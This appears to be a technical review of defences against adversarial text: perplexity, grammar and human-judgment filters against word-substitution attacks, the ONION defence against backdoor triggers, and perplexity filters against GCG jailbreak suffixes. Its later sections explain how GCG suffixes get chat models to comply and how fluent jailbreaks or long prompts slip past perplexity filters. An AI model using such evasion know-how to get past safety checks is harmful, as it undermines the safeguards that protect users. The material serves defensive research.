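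A third test used artificial sentences, which a program created by replacing words in natural sentences so that the probability under one model fell but another model's score did not. For example, changing "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" to "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys" greatly lowered the sentence's probability under GPT-2 but did not lower its ELECTRA score. On pairs of artificial sentences, the three weakest models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

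GPT-2 was the best of the nine models on these pairs, but it still made some bad mistakes. For example, it gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a log-probability of −40 and "You can reach his stories on an instant" −65, though all ten people who saw the pair chose the second sentence.

Golan and colleagues paired natural sentences with artificial versions of them and looked at the cases in which a model rated the artificial version at least as highly as the original. If the model's scores matched human judgment, people would have picked the artificial version at least half the time. Instead, they consistently preferred the natural one, for every model, including GPT-2. This is the most relevant result for filters because a relative limit on probability, based on any of these models, would have accepted the artificial sentences, whose probability had not fallen.

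In each case a second model had given the artificial sentence a low score. RoBERTa, for instance, rated the antelope sentence far below the sentence it was compared with. A filter that required both models to agree would therefore have rejected these sentences, but the program had constructed them so that the models would disagree. The experiment doesn't show how well such a filter would work against sentences written to score well on both models.

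### Average correlation and text chosen by a search

A correlation describes a score's average behavior over a particular collection. The translated sentences ranged from untouched originals to near-gibberish, and such a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. An attack chooses among versions of one text that may differ by a single word. It chooses them to fool a model, which also changes how often the filter's mistakes matter.

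Suppose an attack tries 1,000 replacements, 50 good and 950 bad. (Chiang and Lee's counts suggest that 50 is generous.) A filter that accepts 90% of the good ones and rejects 95% of the bad ones judges almost 95% of all the replacements correctly. It still lets through about 48 bad replacements alongside 45 good ones, because the attack tried so many more bad ones.

The attack then keeps only the replacements that fool the classifier, and odd text may well fool it more often than good text. If 20% of the bad replacements and 5% of the good ones succeed, the successes will include nine or ten bad replacements and two good ones. About four in five successful attacks would then be bad, even though the filter was right almost 95% of the time.

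A longer search makes this worse in a different way. Each new candidate is another chance to find a text that the filter wrongly accepts, so even a rare kind of mistake will turn up eventually. The effect should be strongest when the program adjusts the text to improve the score itself, as Guo and colleagues' attack does with its fluency penalty. A high score then reflects both good English and flaws that the program has found in the language model.

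Correcting for word frequency doesn't solve this. Hu and colleagues note that one could defeat a frequency-corrected score by collecting grammatical sentences made of common words and ungrammatical ones made of rare words. They expect such corrections to help in general, but not when someone has chosen the sentences to defeat them.

Results on ordinary sentences can still help a defender estimate the false positive rate, because most users don't choose their words to get past a filter. These results are much less useful for estimating how many attacks the filter will catch. Measuring that requires people to judge texts that an attack has produced.

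## Human ratings of adversarial text and scorers trained on them

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 adults to judge the output of nine word-substitution attacks. Most earlier studies had fewer than ten judges and covered one or two attacks, usually including one the researchers had designed.

The attacks came from the TextAttack library and targeted classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews, MR film-review sentences and Yelp business reviews. No text was longer than 50 words. Each participant first read five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals, one at a time. For each text, they judged its sentiment, said whether it was grammatical, rated how clear its meaning was, and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts and tried to pick out the replaced words, knowing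 how many there were. Finally, they compared these four with the originals and said whether the changes had introduced grammar errors or changed the meaning.

Participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals to be computer-altered. For texts altered by TextFooler, the figure was 61.5%, close to the 57% in Morris and colleagues' suspicion test.

The overall figure of 60.3% is probably higher than it would be for a typical set of attack outputs, because suspicion rose with the share of words replaced, and real attacks often replace fewer words. The researchers aimed for an even spread of texts with few and many replacements, up to 40% of the words. In the published counts, about 27% of the first-part judgments of altered texts concern the most heavily altered group. TextFooler, by contrast, changed 16.7% of the words in Jin and colleagues' film reviews.

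| Attack | Readers gave the right sentiment (%) | Called computer-altered (%) | "Errors exist" (%) | "Errors added" (%) | Clarity of meaning (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 44.2 | 29.0 | 2.64 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 | 2.40 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 53.8 | 16.4 | 2.88 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 | 44.6 | 34.5 | 3.06 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 | 36.4 | 47.0 | 2.70 |
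| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 | 37.6 | 43.9 | 2.71 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 | 37.4 | 39.1 | 2.34 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 34.5 | 48.0 | 2.26 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 39.1 | 50.5 | 2.72 |
| All altered texts | 71.9 | 60.3 | 38.9 | 40.6 | 2.60 |
| Originals | 88.8 | 21.4 | – | – | 3.44 |

(FGA is a faster version of the genetic-algorithm attack of Alzantot and colleagues, and IGA is another genetic attack. PSO uses a search method called particle swarm optimisation.)

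CLARE shows that an attack can preserve grammar without preserving sentiment. Participants said that it introduced errors in only 16.4% of cases, the lowest rate of the nine, but they gave its texts the right sentiment only 55.4% of the time, barely better than chance. BAE did equally badly. In the test by Guo and colleagues, a sentence encoder had rated BAE's output as much closer to the original than TextFooler's, though on a different task. Both CLARE and BAE take their candidates from a masked language model, which may help explain their low sentiment scores.

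Readers who called a text altered found 45% of the replaced words, or 52% when they knew how many words had been replaced. This is less impressive for the most heavily altered texts, because if 40% of the words were replaced, a reader picking words at random would be right 40% of the time.

### People and LanguageTool answered different questions

LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants said the attack had introduced errors in 40.6%. Dyrmishi and colleagues compare these figures directly and conclude that automatic grammar checks cannot replace human judges. But LanguageTool checked each altered text for any error, and the participants compared it with the original to look for new ones, so an error already in the original counts only toward the first figure.

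The participants' answers about single texts make a better comparison. The published share of texts they found ungrammatical is 38.9%, although that number may actually be the share they found grammatical, for reasons given below. In that case, the ungrammatical share would be about 44%. Either way, people reported errors more than twice as often as LanguageTool did, so the conclusion probably holds. The study gives no matching figure for the original reviews, so it is unclear how many of the errors were already in them.

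How often raters report errors also depends on their English proficiency. Native speakers said that the attack had introduced errors in 45.0% of cases, compared with 31.7% for people with limited working English. A filter tuned to one group's judgments could seem too lenient or too strict to the other.

### Does bad grammar make a text look altered?

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that perceived grammaticality is not associated with naturalness. They write that people were more likely to report grammar errors in altered texts they took for originals (73.0%) than in those they called computer-altered (44.6%). If this is right, grammar filters do not make an attack less noticeable and may make it more noticeable.

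The published table behind these figures can also be read the opposite way. Its columns are headed "Yes", "No" and "Not sure", without the question they answer. The caption describes the numbers as percentages of altered texts that people labelled computer-altered, but the questionnaire included the question "Does the text respect grammar rules?" If the columns are answers to that question, "No" means that the text is ungrammatical.

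| Column | Called computer-altered | Meaning if the column is the answer on the questionnaire | Meaning if the column is "contains errors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 44.6% | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
| No | 73.0% | Ungrammatical | Grammatical |
| Not sure | 63.6% | Unsure | Unsure |

If the ratings are read according to the questionnaire, they show the opposite of the paper's claim, because people judged that 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical were computer-altered, compared with only 44.6% of the texts they found grammatical.

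The results for individual attacks fit this reading. BERT-Attack has the lowest rate under "errors exist" and the highest under "errors added", while CLARE has the reverse. Across all nine attacks, the two columns correlate at about −0.91. As labelled, they imply that the attacks that introduce the most errors produce the texts with the fewest. The results make more sense if "errors exist" counts the people who answered "Yes" to the question about respecting grammar rules. BERT-Attack would then have the fewest grammatical texts and the most introduced errors, as one would expect.

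Dyrmishi and colleagues noticed the reversal and suggest that people judge grammar differently when they can see the original. They also warn against comparing the two columns, because each is based on different texts. But different samples would normally weaken a relationship, and are unlikely to reverse it this neatly.

Another puzzling result points the same way. As the share of replaced words rose, LanguageTool found more errors, but people apparently reported fewer. Dyrmishi and colleagues take this as further evidence that people and grammar checkers disagree. If the answers were reversed, people would also have reported more errors in the more heavily altered texts. However, the share of texts with *introduced* errors showed no clear change as the number of replacements grew, which fits neither reading well.

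The overall totals don't show which reading is correct, because both imply a plausible split of answers. Participants judged 60.33% of all altered texts to be computer-altered, so the three rates in the table must average out to that number. If 38.9% of the answers were "No", then about 36% were "Yes" and 25% "Not sure". If 38.9% were "Yes", then about 44% were "No" and 17% "Not sure".

Dyrmishi's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Security*, repeats the table and the claim, but it uses the same answers and so adds no independent support. A later blog post, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, states more cautiously that minor mistakes did not necessarily make a text feel unnatural if its meaning was clear. Dyrmishi (2023) has released the participants' answers, and a recount would show which reading is right. Until someone does that recount, the reversal is an unconfirmed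 reading of the published tables.

If it is correct, grammar filters are useful but insufficient. Keeping only the texts that readers found grammatical would lower the share that looked altered from 60.3% to 44.6%, still about twice the rate for originals. This drop may overstate the effect of grammar, because readers answered the question about grammar shortly before the one about alteration, and noting an error gave them a reason to suspect alteration.

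Unclear meaning was a stronger sign to participants that a computer had altered a text. They called 86.8% of the texts with the lowest clarity rating computer-altered, compared with 25.5% of those with the highest rating, which is close to the rate for original texts.

### When people choose the replacements

Attack programs may produce text that reads badly because they choose poor words, or because few good words would fool the classifier. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested this by having people carry out the attack. They asked 43 crowd workers to replace single words in IMDB reviews until a classifier changed its prediction, while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. The workers saw the classifier's output after each round of changes. The researchers then ran four attack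 programs on the same 170 reviews, and a separate group rated every version for sentiment and naturalness, each from 1 to 5.

The workers fooled the classifier in 48.8% of cases, compared with 99.4% for TextFooler. Raters judged that 58% of the workers' successful texts kept their original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. Some workers may have given up on synonyms and changed the meaning instead.

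Among the successful texts that kept their sentiment, the workers' versions did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any program. The workers' texts lost an average of 0.50 naturalness points compared with the originals, and TextFooler's lost 0.67. Producing natural adversarial text by replacing single words is therefore hard even for people, and a better filter can only choose among the candidates it is given.

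Raters penalized one odd phrase much less than several. One review that called a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen" had an average naturalness rating of 4.5. Replacing "dullest" with "neatest" (TextFooler) lowered the rating to 4.0, and replacing it with "liest" (BAE), which isn't a word, lowered it to 3.7. A worker's version, with "amazes the mind" for "boggles the mind" and "simplest" for "dullest", still got 4.3, although "amazes the mind" isn't idiomatic. The genetic attack changed several words, producing "big naming stars" and "the dullest cinema i ve always observed", and its version was rated 1.5. Across all the texts that kept their sentiment, naturalness correlated at −0.31 with the share of words replaced.

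Mozes and colleagues also counted LanguageTool alerts, excluding those about capital letters because the reviews were all in lower case. The table shows the share of altered texts with more alerts than the original, alongside the average drop in naturalness.

| Who or what made the changes | Texts with more alerts than the original (%) | Average fall in naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | 22.4 | 0.17 |
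| People | 34.7 | 0.27 |
| Genetic attack | 37.1 | 0.32 |
| TextFooler | 56.5 | 0.68 |
| BAE | 92.4 | 0.89 |

(SememePSO is the attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues call PSO.)

The five sources rank in the same order in both columns, with a correlation of about 0.97. This is further evidence against the claim that grammar and naturalness are unrelated. But the correlation is based on only five averages, and the two columns do not cover quite the same texts, since the naturalness column leaves out those that changed sentiment. The order also does not hold among successful attacks, where BAE lost only 0.20 points. Most of BAE's loss came from texts that had failed to fool the classifier.

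A constraint that allows no new alerts would have rejected 34.7% of the workers' texts, even though the workers were told to keep the grammar correct. Some of those rejections would be correct, because the workers made mistakes, and others would be false alarms.

Even the unaltered reviews averaged 10.8 alerts, which is hard to reconcile with Dyrmishi and colleagues finding any error in only 17.7% of altered texts. The reviews Mozes and colleagues used could be much longer. Their printed example also has "i ve" in place of "I've", a change that could trigger alerts throughout a text. The two teams may also have counted different kinds of alert. LanguageTool figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the text preparation and settings match.

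### Scorers trained on acceptability judgments

Human ratings are too slow and expensive for an attack that tests hundreds of candidates per text, so trained scorers are meant to stand in for the raters. Researchers fine-tune a language model such as BERT on texts that people have already judged until its output comes close to those judgments. The scorer can then rate new texts. Unlike perplexity, its output estimates a human judgment, but only the kind those raters made, on texts like those they saw.

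The best-known training set for this purpose is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which Alex Warstadt and colleagues at New York University released in 2018. It contains more than 10,000 English sentences from linguistics textbooks and articles, each marked acceptable or unacceptable by the linguist who published it. A classifier trained on CoLA labels a single sentence acceptable or unacceptable, with a degree of confidence.

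The TextAttack library offers such a classifier as a constraint. It splits the original and the altered text into sentences, counts how many the classifier accepts in each, and rejects the change if the number falls by more than a set amount. Like the LanguageTool constraint, it compares totals, so it can miss a sentence that became unacceptable if another became acceptable.

The count is even cruder for a short text, because a one-sentence review can only score 1 or 0. If the classifier rejects the original, the score can't fall, and every replacement passes, however bad it is. This could happen with many MR sentences, because they are often fragments.

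CoLA's unacceptable sentences also differ from attack output. Linguists choose or invent them to illustrate particular rules, whereas an attack can put a wrong ending on one word and an absurd synonym two words later. A CoLA classifier should be better at detecting errors like "the three leads was" than merely odd phrases like "lanky flick". Sprouse and colleagues found that linguists' published judgments agree well with crowd ratings of the same sentences, so the labels are probably sound. It is less clear how well a classifier trained on them works on altered film reviews.

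*Elephant in the Room* (2020) compares an automatic fluency score, ACPT, with human ratings of adversarial text and reports good agreement across three attacks. This supports using ACPT to compare attacks, but a filter has to judge individual texts, and a score can rank three attacks correctly by average fluency while misjudging many of their texts.

The raters in that evaluation also found TextFooler's texts slightly more fluent than the originals at one of the attack strengths tested, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants called 61.5% of TextFooler texts computer-altered. The two studies used different texts and asked different questions. A reader asked how natural a review sounds may overlook an odd word that they would notice when looking for signs of tampering.

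### Predicting suspicion on a scale

Tonni and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate how strongly they suspected that a computer had altered a text. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure a reader is, so they used a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). They took 603 MR sentences and produced four altered versions of each, using TextFooler, BAE, the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, and an attack by Pruthi and colleagues that introduces typing errors. Workers rated the sentences one at a time and never saw two versions of the same sentence.

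| Version | Rated 1 or 2 (%) | Rated 4 or 5 (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 17 | 2.05 |
| Alzantot | 71 | 21 | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | 69 | 21 | 2.24 |
| Pruthi (typing errors) | 60 | 30 | 2.55 |
| BAE | 55 | 35 | 2.68 |

Readers were much less suspicious here than in the yes-or-no studies. Only 21% of TextFooler's sentences got a 4 or 5, and the difference between its average rating and that of the originals just missed statistical significance. BAE did worst, although Dyrmishi and colleagues had found it less suspicious than TextFooler. Tonni and colleagues say they don't know why the order changed.

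They point out that counting every rating above 1 as suspicion raises the figure for altered sentences to 71%, nearer to the 60.3% of Dyrmishi and colleagues. But the same rule counts 61% of the originals as suspicious, compared with 21.4% in the other study, so it does not reconcile the results. The heavier alterations in Dyrmishi and colleagues' sample probably explain part of the difference. The answer options may explain some of the rest, because a reader with a slight doubt can choose 2 on a five-point scale but has to call the sentence suspicious or not when there are only two options.

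The ratings also depended on what the workers expected. In a smaller survey with 750 ratings, Tonni and colleagues told people that most of the sentences were computer-altered. The warning made them more suspicious but no better at telling altered sentences from originals. The average rating rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered sentences and rose more, from 2.05 to 2.42, for originals.

Three workers rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same score to only 43. For 111 sentences, more than a third, the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart, and for 23 of these one worker gave a 1 and another a 5. Three of the researchers' colleagues, who did not know the study's purpose, disagreed about as much on a smaller sample.

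This disagreement limits any scorer trained on the ratings. A program that gave every sentence the overall average of 2.35 would have a root-mean-square error of about 1.29 points. A perfect scorer would predict exactly the average rating that a large group of workers would give each sentence. Estimating roughly from the published counts, it would still miss a single worker's rating by between 1.1 and 1.3 points, because the workers differ so much. An error of 1.2 points on unseen sentences could therefore be close to the best possible and still be hardly better than a constant guess. A fair test would need many ratings per sentence, so that the individual differences average out.

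Tonni and colleagues trained a regression model, which outputs a number instead of a category, to predict these suspicion scores. They then built its predictions into attack programs and report that this can produce texts that people are less likely to take for computer-generated. Unlike a grammar checker, such a model can penalise anything that made the raters suspicious, whether or not it breaks a rule. It should also penalise common typing errors less than a grammar checker does, if the raters tolerated them. New readers still have to judge the results, because a search will find this model's mistakes, as it does with any other filter.

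A scorer of this kind would make a poor defence. In the ratings of Tonni and colleagues, a randomly chosen altered sentence has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen original only about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. A model that reproduced the workers' individual ratings perfectly would do no better. Averaging over many workers would separate the two groups of sentences more clearly, but the small gap between the groups' mean scores suggests that a threshold strict enough to catch most altered sentences would also reject many originals.

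### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can also rate a text when prompted. This needs no training set, and the question can be about fluency, grammar, meaning or suspicion. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had people and language models rate news titles from before and after word-substitution attacks. The ratings covered how fluent each title was and how well the altered version kept the meaning. The researchers were unsure what to expect, because altered text is unlike most of the models' training data. Texts that human experts rated higher also tended to get higher ratings from the models.

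*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) presents LLM-Attack and compares its output with that of TextFooler and BAE. Asked to choose the most natural version, human judges and GPT-4 both picked LLM-Attack's in more than half of the cases. The paper cites this agreement as a sign that GPT-4 has great potential as an evaluator.

GPT-4 might favour text that another language model helped to write, which would be a serious flaw in a judge of this comparison. The human judges also preferred LLM-Attack overall, so such a bias isn't needed to explain the result. But two judges can each prefer the same attack in most cases and still often disagree about individual texts. If each picked LLM-Attack 60% of the time, independently of the other, both would pick it in only 36% of cases.

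Both papers therefore support using a language model to rank attacks more than using one as a filter. A filter needs a threshold for single texts, and setting one requires knowing how often the model flags unaltered reviews with slang, typos and missing capitals. The human studies show that the wording of the question also matters. Both tests date from 2023, so their results may not hold for current models.

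## Whole-prompt perplexity thresholds against jailbreak suffixes

A defender cannot ask people to judge the fluency of every incoming text, but a language model can quickly compute the text's perplexity without needing the unaltered version. Researchers first tried this defence on text classifiers.

*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) compared GPT-2 perplexity with other ways of detecting texts altered by the word-substitution attacks TextFooler, TFAdjusted, PWWS and BAE. The paper's own method, which measures how unusual a text looks in the classifier's internal representation, had the highest AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier.

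### ONION and planted trigger words

Perplexity is better suited to finding words unrelated to the surrounding text. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a classifier's training data so that the classifier gives the label the attacker wants when a chosen word or phrase, the trigger, appears in the input, and works normally otherwise. Many triggers are rare, meaningless strings such as "cf".

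Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, present a defence that deletes each word of an incoming text in turn and computes the perplexity of what remains with GPT-2. The suspicion score of word *i* is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the full text and $p_i$ its perplexity without that word. The program removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold, then passes the rest of the text to the classifier. Deletion gives the defender something like the matched pair that an attacker has, because the two versions differ by only one word.

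In tests with five backdoor attacks, ONION lowered the attacks' success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and the classifiers' accuracy on clean text by only 0.99 points. Qi and colleagues examined one attack on film reviews and found that ONION also removed an average of 0.63 harmless words from each clean sentence, most of them rare. In "The movie exists for its soccer action and its fine acting", the word "soccer" scored 86.9, the same as the planted trigger "mb" in another sentence.

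Qi and colleagues conclude that these mistaken removals have little effect, but their counts suggest a somewhat larger one. The classifier correctly classified about 90% of the clean sentences that ONION left unchanged and about 82% of those that lost at least one word, although sentences with rare words may be harder to classify anyway.

ONION was much weaker when the trigger was a whole sentence. With BERT on film reviews, it cut the attack success rate by 24 points for a sentence trigger, compared with 60 for a rare word. *RAP* (2021) explains that inserting a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity, so ONION has no outlier to remove.

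### Why GCG suffixes are unreadable

Jailbreak suffixes were a much easier target for perplexity filters. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of tokens to add after a harmful request. The search tries to maximize the chance that the chat model begins its reply by agreeing, on the theory that a model that has started to comply will usually continue. Suffixes developed on openly available models also worked on public chatbots, including ChatGPT and Bard.

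Unlike Guo and colleagues' attack on classifiers, GCG has no penalty for improbable text, so a readable string has no advantage over an unreadable one. Readable strings are also extremely rare. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. If ordinary text offers roughly 50 plausible choices at each step, only about 10³⁴ of these suffixes look like ordinary text, or one in 10⁵⁶. A search that ignores readability will therefore almost certainly produce a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and symbols.

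Attackers had little reason to avoid this. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* points out that nobody checks a chat model's input by eye, so an inconspicuous attack has little advantage until someone installs a filter.

Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 50, and the scoring model assigns each token of a 20-token jailbreak suffix a probability of one in 20,000. Because perplexity averages logarithms, the whole prompt has a perplexity of 1,000, the geometric mean of 50 and 20,000.

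### A test with GPT-2

Alon and Kamfonas (*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, 2023) tested whether whole-prompt perplexity separates attacks from ordinary prompts. They generated 1,407 attack prompts by running the published GCG program against Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, for 67 harmful requests, and added 79 human-written jailbreaks for GPT-4. For comparison, they collected 174,923 ordinary prompts from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions, general instructions and programming tasks. They scored every prompt with GPT-2.

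They classified prompts by intent and did not require a GCG prompt to have worked on any chat model. But they set aside a small group that still contained only the placeholder text the program starts from. Those prompts had a perplexity below 18 and did not get past any model's safeguards.

Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all except the placeholders were above 200. The human-written jailbreaks scored about the same as ordinary text. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, so no threshold could completely separate attacks from ordinary prompts.

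Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They used LightGBM, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Such a model can learn to flag high perplexity at some lengths and ignore it at others.

They compared the filters by F2 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm):

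$$F_2 = \frac{5 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{4 \cdot \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The score favours recall and weights each missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm. Alon and Kamfonas chose this weighting because they considered missing a real threat worse than rejecting a harmless prompt.

The first two columns of results in the table are theirs. They do not give separate error rates for the two simple thresholds, but we can estimate them from the F2 scores. If the thresholds missed every human-written jailbreak, as the low perplexity of those prompts suggests, the difference between the two columns shows roughly how many attacks each filter caught and how many false alarms it raised. The test set contained 359 GCG prompts, 23 human-written jailbreaks and about 26,000 ordinary prompts.

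| Filter | F2, all attacks (%) | F2, without human-written jailbreaks (%) | GCG prompts caught | False alarms, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3 | 87.0 | 98–100% (estimated) | About 250 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2 | 91.6 | About 93% (estimated) | About 50 |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2 | 99.1 | 99% | About 1 |

(Rounding in the published scores leaves a wide margin for the second row, where between about 20 and 90 false alarms would fit.)

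The best single threshold was 997, effectively 1,000. The two-feature classifier caught more attacks than this threshold and raised far fewer false alarms.

It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. This is a limit of the score itself, because people usually write jailbreaks in ordinary sentences, which a language model finds unsurprising. (Alon and Kamfonas write that every missed attack was human-written, but their table also lists four missed GCG prompts.)

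The overall F2 score of 94.2% therefore depends heavily on the mix of attacks. GCG prompts outnumbered human-written ones by more than 15 to 1. With equal numbers of each, the classifier's F2 score would have been about 55% if its performance on each type had stayed the same.

### Why length helps

A GCG prompt cannot be very short, because it contains a complete request followed by a suffix. Many of the harmless prompts with extreme scores were only a few words long. The two groups have similar perplexities but different lengths, so the classifier can separate them by length.

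One surprising token can push a short message over the threshold because perplexity is averaged over so few tokens. A long message usually exceeds the threshold only if many of its tokens are surprising, which is rare in harmless English but typical of GCG prompts.

A perplexity threshold of 1,000 would reject "This film is goodd", an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, because of one typo. A classifier that also uses the text's length could accept it.

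The improvement may be partly specific to this test. All the machine-generated attacks came from one program with its default settings, and each of the 67 harmful requests appeared with many different suffixes. Alon and Kamfonas do not report keeping all the prompts for one request on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the classifier was probably trained on the same requests it was tested on. It may have learned the typical length and perplexity of this program's output as much as any general sign of an attack. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that the scores could shift if the attack program ran for longer.

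### Harmless prompts with high scores

Alon and Kamfonas found the highest scores among single words and short phrases from conversations, particularly when they contained:

- words in languages other than English
- mathematical expressions
- program code
- misspelled English
- unusual symbols

Most of these occur because OpenAI trained GPT-2 mainly on web pages that people had selected for quality. Ordinary English prose therefore gets a low perplexity, but other kinds of text may not. A high score means that a prompt is unlike GPT-2's training data, which is true of a GCG suffix but can also be true of a correct Finnish sentence or a pasted error message.

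The errors therefore fall unevenly, so a filter with a low average false positive rate could still reject a large share of the prompts from people who write in another language or ask for help with code. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) recommend checking their own detector's false positive rates separately across languages and subjects when deploying it. The same advice applies to whole-prompt perplexity filters.

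In the conversations with GPT-4, the program returned no valid perplexity for one-word messages such as "yes", "continue" and "thanks", because a single token gives GPT-2 no earlier text to predict it from. Anyone who deploys a perplexity filter needs a separate rule for these messages. One solution would be to score them together with the earlier conversation, since they make sense only in that context.

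The estimated 50 false alarms at a threshold of 1,000 are about 0.2% of the ordinary test prompts, but real traffic could easily produce a higher rate. Two-thirds of the ordinary prompts came from a single collection of instructions, and several other sources supplied long passages of edited prose inside a fixed template. Only 6,994 prompts, or 4%, were messages people typed in conversation, and these included many of the short replies that are hardest to score. *Baseline Defenses*, which used different scoring models and thresholds, found that plain perplexity filters flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions on average.

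### When attacks are rare

The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare attacks are. Let *a* be the share of prompts that are attacks, *r* the share of attacks that the filter catches and *f* its false positive rate. The share of false alarms is then

$$\frac{f(1-a)}{f(1-a) + ra}$$

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and the filter catches every attack but also flags 1% of benign prompts. Among 10,000 prompts, it would flag one attack and about 100 benign prompts, so about 99% of the flagged prompts would be benign. At ten million prompts a day, it would wrongly flag about 100,000.

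The table applies the formula to this example and to the error rates estimated from Alon and Kamfonas's test. The last row again uses a 1% false positive rate, but with a much higher assumed frequency of attacks.

| Share of prompts that are attacks | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms in every 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 100% | 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% (threshold of 1,000) | 93% | 96 |
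| 1 in 10,000 | 0.004% (perplexity and length) | 99% | 29 |
| 1 in 25 | 1% | 100% | 19 |

Reducing the false positive rate from 1% to 0.2% hardly changes the result when attacks are this rare. The two-feature classifier looks much better, but its estimated false positive rate is based on about one false alarm among 26,000 prompts. Another sample of the same size might contain five, and at that rate about two in three alarms would be false.

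Nobody knows the right value of *a* for every service. Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a test stream in which 4.2% of the prompts were attacks, citing logs of real conversations in which 3–10% of inputs were toxic or unsafe. Those inputs include insults and plainly worded harmful requests, most of which contain no optimised suffix. The share of GCG prompts is probably far lower on most services, so the first three rows of the table are likely more realistic than the last.

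How much false alarms matter depends on what the service does with flagged prompts. If it refuses them all, a filter with a 1% false positive rate blocks one harmless prompt in 100. If it instead runs a second check that takes more compute, the same filter lets it skip that check on about 99% of its traffic, and most users with unusual prompts would notice only a short delay.

### Later tests

Alon and Kamfonas scored prompts only with GPT-2 and generated their attacks against one chat model. Later work with other models confirms that GCG prompts have unusually high perplexity.

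*Baseline Defenses*, which appeared soon after GCG, found that at most 1% of GCG prompts passed the filter on any of the five chat models it tested. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) reports perplexities above 6,000 for most of its GCG prompts made with Llama 2. Plain harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, score between about 5.6 and 320. A threshold between 320 and 6,000 would therefore catch most of these attacks. But AdvBench requests are well-formed English sentences, so these scores do not show how many short, foreign-language or code-filled prompts the same threshold would reject.

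*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) tests a newer pair of models, using Qwen2.5-7B to score attacks made against Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers pooled the prompts from GCG and three other attack methods and removed the 20% with the highest perplexity. The published counts imply that each method contributed 1,040 prompts and that 827 of the 832 removed prompts came from GCG. The other 213 GCG prompts passed the filter, and 61 of them were successful jailbreaks.

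The cut-off removed a fixed share of the pool, smaller than the quarter that GCG supplied, so some GCG prompts were bound to remain however high they scored. Their survival is therefore not evidence that a fifth of GCG prompts look like ordinary text. The pool contained no harmless prompts, so the false positive rate is unknown. The result does show that GCG prompts still had the highest scores with a scoring model several years newer than GPT-2.

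Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that whole-prompt perplexity distinguished attacks from harmless prompts about as well as guessing, with an AUC between 0.46 and 0.51 on six versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5. They had deliberately chosen harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of attacks designed to read fluently. GCG supplied only 200 of the 1,012 attacks in each test. The result shows that perplexity is useless when harmless and hostile prompts have the same range of scores, but it cannot show how often that happens in real traffic.

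Alon and Kamfonas found that perplexity detection missed human-written jailbreaks, and this weakness has persisted. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a test in which a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts at any of five thresholds.

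## Perplexity scored by window, token and sequence

A whole-prompt perplexity filter can miss a short strange passage in a long prompt, because perplexity averages over all the tokens. Suppose a prompt has 475 ordinary tokens with a mean loss of 3 nats, followed by a 25-token jailbreak suffix with a mean loss of 9. (A token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model gives it.) The mean loss for the whole prompt is

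$$\frac{475 \cdot 3 + 25 \cdot 9}{500} = 3.3$$

and the perplexity is the exponential of 3.3, or about 27. The ordinary part alone has a perplexity of 20 and the suffix alone about 8,100. No sensible threshold would reject a score of 27, which is well within the normal range for harmless text. At the threshold of 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas, the filter would catch this suffix only if the text before it had 13 tokens or fewer.

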